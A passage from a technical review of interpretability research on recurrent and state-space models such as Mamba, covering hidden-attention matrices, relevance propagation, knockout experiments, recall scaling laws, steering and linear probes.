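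The account also helped fix a failure on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, where activity faded before long paths could connect. Multiplying the relevant recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve one kind of maze at sizes up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. On large boards, a small probe replaced the network's final layers, which accept only the original size. A factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one 40-by-40 level.

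It is less clear whether all this amounts to search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, partly because a probe for such values had failed. The 2025 study found competing routes active at the same time and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. Both findings can hold if the routes compete square by square, with no score for a complete plan. Whether that counts as optimisation depends more on the definition than on further measurement.

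Four more networks trained from different random seeds had similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But 21 channels in the main network still have no label, and the account doesn't explain when the player switches from one box to another. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to the board can also change the plan.

### What made these networks tractable

All these networks were small and worked on discrete problems whose rules the researchers knew. The largest hidden state in the MIPS benchmark had 81 numbers. The Sokoban network was much bigger, but each position in its state corresponds to a square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan at any square.

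Text has no such map, and an exact automaton may not exist. Even Mess3, with three hidden causes, has infinitely many belief states, so a finite automaton can only approximate its ideal predictor. Large vocabularies are also a problem, because L* has to test every symbol from every state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) addresses this with automata that can handle very large or infinite sets of symbols.

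Some recent extraction work studies transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers short programs from small models trained on formal problems. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) also tests its programs, by replacing attention heads with them and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The behaviour changes little for a substantial fraction of attention patterns, even in current language models. The same test would suit the programs that MIPS extracts, with each program replacing the hidden-state update it is meant to describe.

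## Rewriting a state-space layer as an attention matrix

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which sets how much the later token takes from the earlier one. These weights form a table, and much of the interpretability work on transformers starts from that table. A Mamba layer only updates its state and doesn't compute such a table, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed how to recover one.

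### Unrolling the recurrence

Write a_t for exp(Δ_t A) and b_t for Δ_t B_t, so that Mamba's update is h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, with output y_t = C_t h_t. Starting from an empty state, the first three steps are

h_1 = b_1 x_1
h_2 = a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2
h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3

Multiplying the last line by C_3 gives the third output as a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, the weight of input j in output i is

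α_ij = C_i (a_i a_{i-1} … a_{j+1}) b_j

Here b_j sets how the input enters the state, the product of the a's is how much of it remains after the later tokens, and C_i sets how the layer reads it out at step i.

Suppose the state is a single number and the tokens produce a_2 = 0.5, a_3 = 0.8, b = (1, 0.25, −1) and C = (1, 1, 2). The weights are then

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
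| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −2 |

The 0.8 in the bottom row, for instance, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1. If the inputs are 2, 4 and 1, the states are 2, 2 and 0.6, and the outputs are 2, 2 and 1.2. The bottom row gives the same third output, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 1.2.

These weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1, because Mamba has no softmax, the step that turns a transformer's scores into proportions. They also depend on what lies between the two tokens. The product of the a's equals exp(A × the sum of the Δs in between), so if A = −1 and those Δs add up to 3, the weight falls to 5% of what it would otherwise be.

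The derivation only requires the update to be linear in the state once the coefficients are known, so it also works for Mamba-3 and for the Gated DeltaNet layers in the Qwen models, where the a's are matrices. It fails for a tanh RNN because tanh acts on the old state and the new input together, so their contributions no longer add.

A Mamba layer runs a separate recurrence for each channel, and each component of a channel's state has its own table. Bhattacharya's exact sum over state components relies on the same separation. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba, which has 384 channels per layer, with a small vision transformer, which has 3 attention heads. With 16 state components per channel, the Mamba layer has 6,144 tables, compared with the transformer's 3.

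Each channel has its own attention matrix, and there are too many to inspect individually, so researchers usually average them over channels. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) defends averaging by arguing that the channels share B and C and their matrices differ relatively little. Mamba-2 has fewer matrices to inspect. All the channels in a head share their coefficients, so each head has a single matrix, like an attention head. Dao and Gu introduced this design in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which also proves that some SSMs are equivalent to a form of attention without softmax.

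### From weights to heatmaps

Ali and colleagues first used the attention matrices to explain image classifiers. They averaged the matrices within each layer, combined them across layers, and weighted the result by how strongly the output for a given class responded to each layer, which produced a heatmap of the image. When they blacked out the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, the area under the accuracy curve was 16.6, compared with 39.6 when they started from the lowest-ranked pixels, so the Mamba heatmaps did pick out pixels that mattered. The gap was wider for the transformer, at 15.4 and 48.1, but the two models may also differ in how well they tolerate black patches.

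The method has since spread to other fields. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), for example, uses hidden attention to explain a vision Mamba model that scores how well proteins fit together.

But a large weight on an input of zero contributes nothing, and a matrix from one layer doesn't show what later layers do with the output. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used relevance propagation instead. This method distributes the model's output score back to the inputs, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In a selective SSM, the coefficients A, B and C depend on the input, and differentiating through them changes the total, so they hold these coefficients fixed at the values computed for that input.

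With fixed coefficients, the layer is y = αx, where α is the attention matrix. MambaLRP computes the relevance of input j as the sum over outputs i of g_i α_ij x_j, where α_ij is the weight of input j in output i and g_i is how strongly the final score responds to output i.

The measure of faithfulness on ImageNet was the gap between the results of removing the least relevant patches first and removing the most relevant first. MambaLRP scored 4.7, against 2.7 for the best attention-based method. Letting the derivatives run through the SSM's coefficients lowered MambaLRP's score to 0.14. In one image, the method also exposed a Chinese watermark that had influenced the classification.

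Holding the coefficients fixed leaves out part of a token's influence, as the three-token example shows. If we replace the second token with one that erases more, so that a_2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight of the first input in the third output drops from 0.8 to 0.16, although the first and third tokens haven't changed. The table and MambaLRP count only the content the second token added, not this erasure. The removal tests do include such effects, because the model recomputes its coefficients after each removal, and MambaLRP still did better than the other methods. That is good evidence about the ranking of inputs on average, but a token that mainly clears the state could still rank too low.

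### Cutting single connections

Researchers who study transformers often set an attention weight to zero and see whether the answer changes. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues did the same with the attention weights recovered from Mamba in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). They used prompts about 672 facts, such as the owner of Beats Music, that every model they compared had completed correctly. For each prompt, they cut the connections from chosen tokens to the last token across nine consecutive layers.

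Blocking information from the subject ("Beats Music") in the layers somewhat past the middle lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The relation ("is owned by") mattered to GPT-2 mainly in the earliest layers and to the Mamba models in later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the text, whatever it was.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. This is hard to explain, and they leave the cause open. The test included only facts that the models already got right, so an edit that made the model more confident in any answer, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

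Zeroing a weight also may not fully cut the connection. Before the recurrence, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, a learned weighted sum of the current token and the three before it. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* that the next three tokens therefore also carry traces of the token being blocked. When they subtracted a single connection, the model could often still use information from the blocked token. Endy and colleagues reply that simple zeroing reproduces the patterns known from transformers. They can both be right, because a drop in accuracy shows that the connection mattered, but if accuracy doesn't change, the information may have reached later tokens by another route.

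Endy and colleagues also cut connections in only some of the channels. Cutting them in the slowest-decaying third of channels had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little effect. This counts against averaging over channels, though the result follows partly from the formula. In a fast-decaying channel, the weight between distant tokens is already close to zero, so cutting it changes little.

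### Facts and names

Much of the early work on Mamba did not need the attention matrix. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools built for transformers on Mamba and another recurrent design, RWKV, and found that they mostly worked. One tool, which steers a model by adding a vector to its activations, shifted the probability of a targeted behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. These tools mainly read or edit the residual stream, which Mamba and transformers both have, so we learn little about the recurrent state from their success. Paulo and colleagues also steered by editing the state itself. This worked, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

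Sharma and colleagues looked for where a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, then on the same prompt about Pelé, and copied single activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the answer "basketball". Across 400 facts, the activations that stood out were at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, which is also the pattern in transformers.

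Sharma and colleagues then edited facts in the model by making a small change to one weight matrix. This worked best on the matrix that produces each layer's final output, after the recurrence. Facts learned in training are stored in the weights, and the state only has to carry what the model has retrieved for the current text. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited matrix, and the paper cites earlier findings that the best places to edit are often not where tracing finds an effect.

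Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, came closer to examining the hidden state. Their 48-layer, 370-million-parameter model had to complete a short text with the right name. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone the model must name. The answer is Lucas, the only name that appears once in the text.

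They blocked every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy recovered. Layer 39 was always the first layer they had to unblock. For each name, they also averaged the input to that layer's recurrence. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model rank the new name above the original more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the second sentence fitted much less well, so an earlier layer must already have marked the repeated names.

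Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39's short convolution shifted each name by one token, so the layer wrote the name into its state at the comma or word that followed. They could not explain why the layer did this.

### The short convolution

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on associative recall, where a model reads pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, then sees C again and must answer 3. Transformers solve this by induction. One layer copies information about each key (C) to the position of its value (3), and a later layer attends to the position that matches the query.

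To see how each model found the answer, researchers replaced one key with a wrong one, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original activations at a single position between the two layers. In transformers, restoring the value's position repaired the answer. In most Mamba models, only restoring the query's position did, so the first layer must have done the whole task by itself. The largest Mamba gave the right answer a probability of 90%, compared with 100% for the transformer.

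Mamba needed its short convolution to learn the task. It failed without the convolution or when the convolution covered only the current token, and succeeded when it covered two or more tokens. Of the ten trained Mambas that did reasonably well, nine used the first layer's convolution to move the key's information to the *next* key, and one moved it to the value. Arora and colleagues count both as induction, because the convolution first joins the key and value, and the recurrent state then retrieves the pair.

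Each update writes x_t to the state in a direction set by B_t. Without a convolution, x_t and B_t come from the same token, so a first layer alone cannot write "3 belongs to C" in one step, because no single token contains both "3" and "C".

So an account that covers only the state of such a model will miss how the pairs are formed. It can also mislead, because the columns of the attention table stand for inputs that the convolution has already mixed. In the example, C and 3 would enter the state together at F, so the row for the final C would have its large weight under F. A reader would conclude that the model had looked up the wrong pair.

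It is unclear how far this extends beyond small models on artificial data. Arora and colleagues also built a task in which key and value can be any distance apart in a tree-structured text. Mamba reached 93% on this task even without the convolution, using two-layer induction much like a transformer's, so the recurrence can join pairs on its own. In a large language model, one would have to check each layer to see whether the convolution or the recurrence joins them.

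### What the table leaves out

The three-token example also shows that the table records where the state's value came from but can't reveal what that value represents. The state is 2 after the first token and 2 again after the second, so the layer will process any later tokens identically in both cases. The table's rows still differ, because the first 2 comes entirely from one input and the second comes half from each of two inputs.

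A change of coordinates leaves the weights unchanged, as it does CAᵏB. The table therefore avoids the ambiguity that affects single state components, but for the same reason it contains no information about how the state is organised.

A weight also does not show that the model uses an input. In the one-number model from the beginning, the latest three inputs always have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the state, but the thresholded output depends only on the latest input.

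In that model, the weights are the same for every sequence, but Mamba's have to be recomputed by running the model on each text. A collection of tables therefore can't replace an update rule. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one channel has about half a million weights, while its state may have only 16 numbers. A claim about many tables can still be tested, such as Endy and colleagues' claim that the last token draws on the subject in certain layers. But they note that their method doesn't show what information passes along a connection.

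In some models, the attention matrix hardly reflects the input. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Token Merging*, found that the attention maps of a vision Mamba peaked around the classification token, whatever the picture showed. They attribute this to the decay factors, which dominate the formula for the maps because it leaves out the inputs themselves. Maps of the hidden states, which do include the inputs, followed the content of the picture more closely. Their evidence is a set of heatmaps, but Ali and colleagues had seen the same bias towards nearby patches when they averaged over a whole test set. Finding out what the state holds requires decoding the state itself, as *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) does for associative recall.

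## Reading the memory held in a state-space model

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* gives the clearest example so far of reading a Mamba state. The task is associative recall, in which a model must give the value that followed a key. The state of a trained model looks like random numbers, but multiplying it on both sides by matrices built from the model's weights turns it into a table with large entries where a key and a value appeared together.

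### Storing facts in compressed form

The explanation is for a simplified layer without gates, nonlinear functions or decay. The state is a grid of numbers H, and each step adds to it:

H_t = H_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Here v_t is a vector for the current token and k_t is a vector for the previous token, which the short convolution supplies. The product v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix containing each entry of v_t multiplied by each entry of k_t.

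A state could store facts without compression by having a row for every value and a column for every key, with a 1 for each fact. For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, that would take about a million numbers. The trained model instead gives each token a vector of D numbers for its role as a value and a vector of N numbers for its role as a key, so the state needs only D × N numbers. To look up a query, the model multiplies the state by the query's key vector, which gives a sum of the stored value vectors, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. It then compares this sum with every token's value vector and picks the best match.

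Suppose that A has the key vector (1, 0) and B has (0.6, 0.8), and the model has read the sequence A 6 B 3. If we leave the values uncompressed, the state has the row (1, 0) for 6 and the row (0.6, 0.8) for 3. Taking the dot product of each row with A's key vector gives 6 a score of 1 and 3 a score of 0.6, so the answer is 6. With B's key vector the scores swap, and the answer is 3.

Putting the results of both queries side by side gives the table

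| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

This is a blurred copy of the original table, which had 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The study decompresses the state in the same way, but for all keys at once and with compressed values. Each column is essentially the layer's own output for one possible query, so this decoder is less likely than a separately trained one to find information that the model does not use.

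The choice of coordinates is arbitrary here too, so the researchers examined only products of weights that stay the same when the token vectors are rotated. In a trained linear model, these products had the predicted structure, in which the current token is compared only with stored keys and only stored values reach the output. The products also contained patterns that helped the model tell keys from values, so the match was not exact.

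### How many facts fit

Adding a third fact, C 3, with the key vector (0.8, −0.6) for C, makes the model answer the query A incorrectly. The correct answer, 6, still scores 1, but 3 scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 because two overlaps between keys, each too small to cause an error alone, add up.

The scaling law estimates how often this happens. If the vectors are random and have length 1, two keys typically overlap by about 1/√N and two values by about 1/√D. Each irrelevant fact therefore changes a wrong token's score by about 1/√(ND), up or down. With N_f facts, these errors have a variance of about N_f/(ND). The right value also overlaps with the wrong token, which adds 1/D to the variance, for a total of (N_f + N)/(ND).

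Among V tokens, the largest error is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations. The right answer wins if its score of 1 is larger than that error, which leads to

P(recall) ≈ Φ(√(ND/(aN_f + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several, because tokens in the query section also write to the state.

For 16 facts, a vocabulary of 1,024 and N = 16, the formula predicts 61% recall at D = 32 and 97% at D = 64. The state has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. No recurrent model with a fixed number of bits per state entry can avoid this growth, because its state needs enough bits to specify a value for every fact.

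Trained linear models followed the curve closely. Full Mamba models did too, after the researchers fitted a separate value of *a*, about half the value for linear models. These results use the best of several training runs, so they show what a model of a given size can learn, not what a typical run achieves. Pretrained Mamba-2 models also recalled less as the number of facts grew, but it is still unknown whether the formula predicts recall in ordinary text.

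### Two attempts to read states from text

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) hoped to use Mamba's final state as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They took the state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba, averaged the 16 components of each channel, and trained a small classifier on the result. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the classifier labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. The state vectors of different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means identical directions).

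Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier received an effectively constant input, but their other results don't fit this. The same readout classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy. Similarities between raw states also correlated with human ratings of sentence similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.281, compared with 0.236 for the model's averaged outputs. States with a high cosine similarity can still differ in useful ways. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number distinguishes them.

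Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, recovered much more information from the states of four larger Mamba models. They compared the recurrent state, which carries information from all the tokens so far, with the residual stream, the running vector for each token.

To read both, they used the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced for transformers in July 2026. The lens turns an internal activation h into a ranked list of words. It uses the matrix

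J = average of ∂Z/∂h

where Z is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors at the current and later tokens. The average is over 1,000 text passages. Multiplying an activation by J translates it into the final layer's coordinates, and the model's own output weights then give every word a score. Wang and Reid built a state lens by replacing h with the recurrent state, so that J includes effects that reach the output through later states. Nobody trains either lens on labelled concepts.

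The researchers tested the lenses on concepts that a model needs but that don't appear in the prompt. For example, a question about which state the Space Needle is in requires the concept of Seattle. The tests covered six families of tasks, including multi-step questions, arithmetic and correcting typos. The best state lens beat the residual lens on five families in Mamba-1, all six in Mamba-2, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another.

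These counts favour the state somewhat, because Wang and Reid chose the better of two state lenses for each family. The counts also include both small and large differences. On arithmetic, for example, Mamba-2's state scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its residual stream scored 0.460. On poetry, the state scored only 0.101, which was still higher than the residual stream's score.

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

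| | Wagh and Singh | Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 130 million parameters | 1.5 to 2.8 billion |
| What they read | Final state, averaged over components | All components, at nearly every layer |
| Decoder | Classifier trained on labels | Map computed from the model's derivatives |
| What they looked for | A property of the whole sentence | A particular word |

The averaging alone could explain much of the disagreement. In the recall example, averaging the two columns of the state is the same as looking up the query (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't match any token's key. The result gives 6 a score of 0.5 and 3 a score of 0.7, and loses the information about which value belongs to which key.

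A trained probe can succeed when it receives the whole state. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) trained linear probes on the unaveraged states of two Mamba-2 models to recover which of 20 professions the text had paired with a requested name. The probes worked, particularly when the text marked the right entry. But these models had 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, so their size may also have contributed to the probes' success. Training Wagh and Singh's classifier on the unaveraged state of their small model would help separate the effect of scale from that of averaging.

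Wang and Reid also followed concepts through the text. In one layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned. However, a concept missing from the state lens may still be in the model. Mamba-2 correctly answered a question that required it to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May, even though the lens never ranked May in its top 100.

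### What Mamba forgets

Recovering single words doesn't show how much of a text the state retains. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole passages from the state. They ran a frozen Mamba over a text, copied its final state into a second Mamba, and trained the second model to reproduce the text. The copy included the short window of recent inputs that the convolution keeps.

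With the 130-million-parameter model, reconstructions of 4 tokens scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original, while reconstructions of 256 tokens scored 66.6. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text. In news text, the reconstructions missed 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the tokens in organisations' names. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%. At 256 tokens, the smaller model's reconstructions scored 41.6 on mathematics problems and 69.7 on web text. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, compared with 65.3 for versions in Standard American English.

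When the text was one token repeated many times, the second model made a different kind of error. It usually produced the right token but, except at the shortest length, didn't stop at the right point.

Hossain and colleagues link forgetting to rarity in the training data. In their sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (words such as "the") about 16,000 times. They also found more omissions in passages that were harder for Mamba to predict.

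But the decoder is itself a language model, so it can guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words but not a missing phone number. Some of the difference between common and rare tokens may therefore reflect what the decoder can fill in rather than what the state retained. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors could be mistaken for forgetting, but argue that the effect is small because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as better recall in larger models.

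Sequences of random numbers were the extreme case, scoring 0.5 at 256 tokens. The state contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so it isn't obviously too small. The model had learned to predict text, which rarely requires remembering 256 random numbers, and the decoder had also learned from ordinary text.

### Why retrieval can fail with room to spare

The usual explanation for Mamba's poor retrieval is that its state fills up. Yarden and colleagues tested two models in a case where this shouldn't matter. They told each model whose phone number to look for before it read a phonebook, so it only had to keep ten digits. Both models still did worse as the phonebook grew.

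Writing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The researchers ran the model on each phonebook with and without the word and compared the timestep gates (Δ), which set how strongly each token overwrites the state. Copying the gates for the ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy to nearly the level of the marked version, and copying the unmarked run's gates into the marked one removed the benefit. Multiplying the gates for those digits by a large enough factor produced almost perfect recall, while shrinking them brought accuracy close to zero.

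The gates fail because each layer computes Δ from its current representation of the token. A digit in the right phone number looks like any other digit until earlier layers add the information that it belongs to the requested person. When the word "target" appeared next to the entry, a linear probe could distinguish relevant digits from irrelevant ones within one or two layers. Without that word, the probe reached its best accuracy only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already updated their states.

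Multiplying the gates works only if someone already knows where the answer is, so it isn't a practical fix. But it shows that these states could hold the number and that the later steps could retrieve it.

### The components in use keep changing

Individual state components are also hard to label because, as Bhattacharya found, which components carry a layer's output depends on the text. The components that keep information longest vary most in importance, because they accumulate information from many tokens of context.

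Bhattacharya tested two ways of removing half the components of each channel. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, keeping the same components for every text raised perplexity from 12.38 to 14.16. Choosing them separately for each passage, after measuring their use on that passage, gave a perplexity of 11.84, slightly better than the full model.

The second figure depends on choosing the components after seeing the text they are tested on. When Bhattacharya chose components using the first half of a passage and tested them on the second half, the gain was only a quarter as large, and the full model did better. The important components changed within a few hundred tokens, so a description of what a component does at one point in a passage may not hold later on.

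The overall pattern of component use can still be informative. Bhattacharya trained a two-layer Mamba on data from a system that switched between two sets of linear rules. A linear probe identified the active rules with 100% accuracy from how much each component contributed to the output. In language models, the same kind of probe distinguished prose, code and technical text with 99.7% average accuracy, although these types of text are easy to tell apart.

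### Sparse autoencoders

Combinations of components might keep a stable meaning even if single components don't. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained to reconstruct an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to label each entry, or feature, by looking at the text that activates it.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared 12,288 features from Mamba-130M with 32,768 from Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they paired each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features were "aligned" with one in Pythia.

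The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is, and counted the pair as aligned if the score was above 0.35. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and did not compare them with scores for randomly paired features. The best pair scored only 0.41, so even its features were active together on less than half of the tokens where either was active. Two unrelated features would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52% of tokens. Features in a sparse dictionary should be active far less often, but a random baseline is needed to rule out chance overlap.

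Three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features help Mamba reset its state at boundaries, but they didn't test this. The third responded to a mixture of timestamps, web addresses and foreign words. The researchers attribute this mixture to Mamba's limited state, though they acknowledge that their smaller Mamba dictionary could also have caused it.

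Both SAEs read the residual stream, so comparing them gives little information about what the recurrent state holds. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to the recurrent state itself.

### Does successful steering show understanding?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Mohan and colleagues used it to improve Mamba's performance. They looked for an "activation subspace bottleneck", a small part of the network that restricts the flow of information, and settled on layer 20 of 24 in Mamba-130M. They tested 668 of the 768 directions in that layer by setting each to zero and measuring the effect on next-token accuracy. They multiplied the 435 most important directions by 5 and another 155 by 2, factors they had found by trial and error on general text.

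The method raised performance by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual benchmarks. That could make it useful, but it is weak evidence for the bottleneck, because the edit changed 590 of the 768 directions, or 77% of the layer's activations. Amplifying most of a layer might help for several reasons, and the method doesn't identify what any of the directions represent.

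The results are also inconsistent. The paper gives Mamba's largest gain as 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but gives its average gain as 23.32%. In a separate comparison on IFEval, the chosen edit scored 72.5%, the same as the unedited model. Edits to other layers or to randomly chosen directions scored lower, so the choice of target mattered, but in this test it only avoided a drop in score.

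Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. They changed seven things at once and didn't test them separately, so the improvement can't confirm that the bottleneck was the cause.

Steering can produce the intended word without showing that the model uses the concept behind it. Wang and Reid edited Mamba-2's residual stream and state to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil. With their best method, the new word appeared among the model's top five predictions in 333 of 335 cases. But the Jacobian lens finds directions that tend to make a word more likely, so pushing along one should raise that word's probability whatever role the direction normally plays.

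Questions that require a further step are a harder test. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac", but the edited models often answered "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right answer in 16 of 90 cases, and editing both the state and the residual stream never produced it.

The gate experiments are better evidence of understanding because Yarden and colleagues made a specific claim about what was wrong. They changed the gates for only ten tokens and found an effect in both directions. However, their claim is about when the model stores information and doesn't cover how the state represents a phone number.

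For associative recall, we can use an explanation of the stored contents to predict an edit's side effects as well as its intended effect. In the example with two facts, suppose we want to change A's value from 6 to 9. We subtract A's key vector from the row for 6 and add it to the row for 9, which should change the answer for A to 9. The answer for B should remain 3, but because the keys of A and B overlap, B's score for 6 should fall from 0.6 to 0 and its score for 9 should rise from 0 to 0.6.

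## What a linear probe on a hidden state shows

Researchers usually look for a quantity in a hidden state by training a linear probe. They run the network on many sequences, record the state h at a chosen step of each, and pair it with the correct value f of the quantity. Keeping the network fixed, they choose a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b is as close to f as possible. If the quantity is a category, the probe gives each category a score and predicts the one with the highest score. The probe's accuracy on sequences not used to fit it shows how well the quantity can be read linearly from states like these.

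A linear probe can fail to recover a quantity that the state contains. The state of the one-number model from the beginning contains the last three inputs exactly, but a linear probe can only compare that state with a threshold. If the inputs are random 0s and 1s, the best threshold recovers the latest input every time, the one before it 75% of the time, and the one before that 62.5% of the time.

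A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable to predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear encoding is testable only if it names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, and specifies whether the feature is claimed to be decodable or to be used by the network.

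### What to compare the accuracy with

Researchers have probed recurrent states since at least 2016, when Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the hidden states of a translation network. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews the work that followed and points out that a score of, say, 87.8% means little without a comparison. One possible baseline is the score of a probe trained on the same kind of network with random weights.

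In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs that read text in both directions. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, compared with 96.3% on an untrained LSTM. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word needs little other information to predict its part of speech.

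"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by recognising words. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing in ELMo's training relates to these tags, so a probe on its hidden states has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

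| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and learned most of the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity was also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for the untrained LSTM (20.6), although their accuracies were almost equal.

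When the label depends on the whole history, a probe's easiest shortcut may be to use the position in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore uses a control that gives all states at the same position the same random label. For Mamba and transformers, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that swaps whole label sequences between inputs. On parity, the control probes stayed at 50% accuracy, while the real probes were almost always right.

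Good controls rule out the possibility that the probe has learned the task by itself, but, as Belinkov stresses, they can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

### Why the best decoder can fail at steering

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the fitting method can point a probe away from the directions a network uses. The paper compares ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

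To see the difference, centre the activations and the target so that their averages are zero, and describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the best weight for each direction doesn't depend on the others. For one direction, let z_j be the coordinate of example j and f_j its target value. The weight w minimises

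Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing both sums by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a direction that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance.

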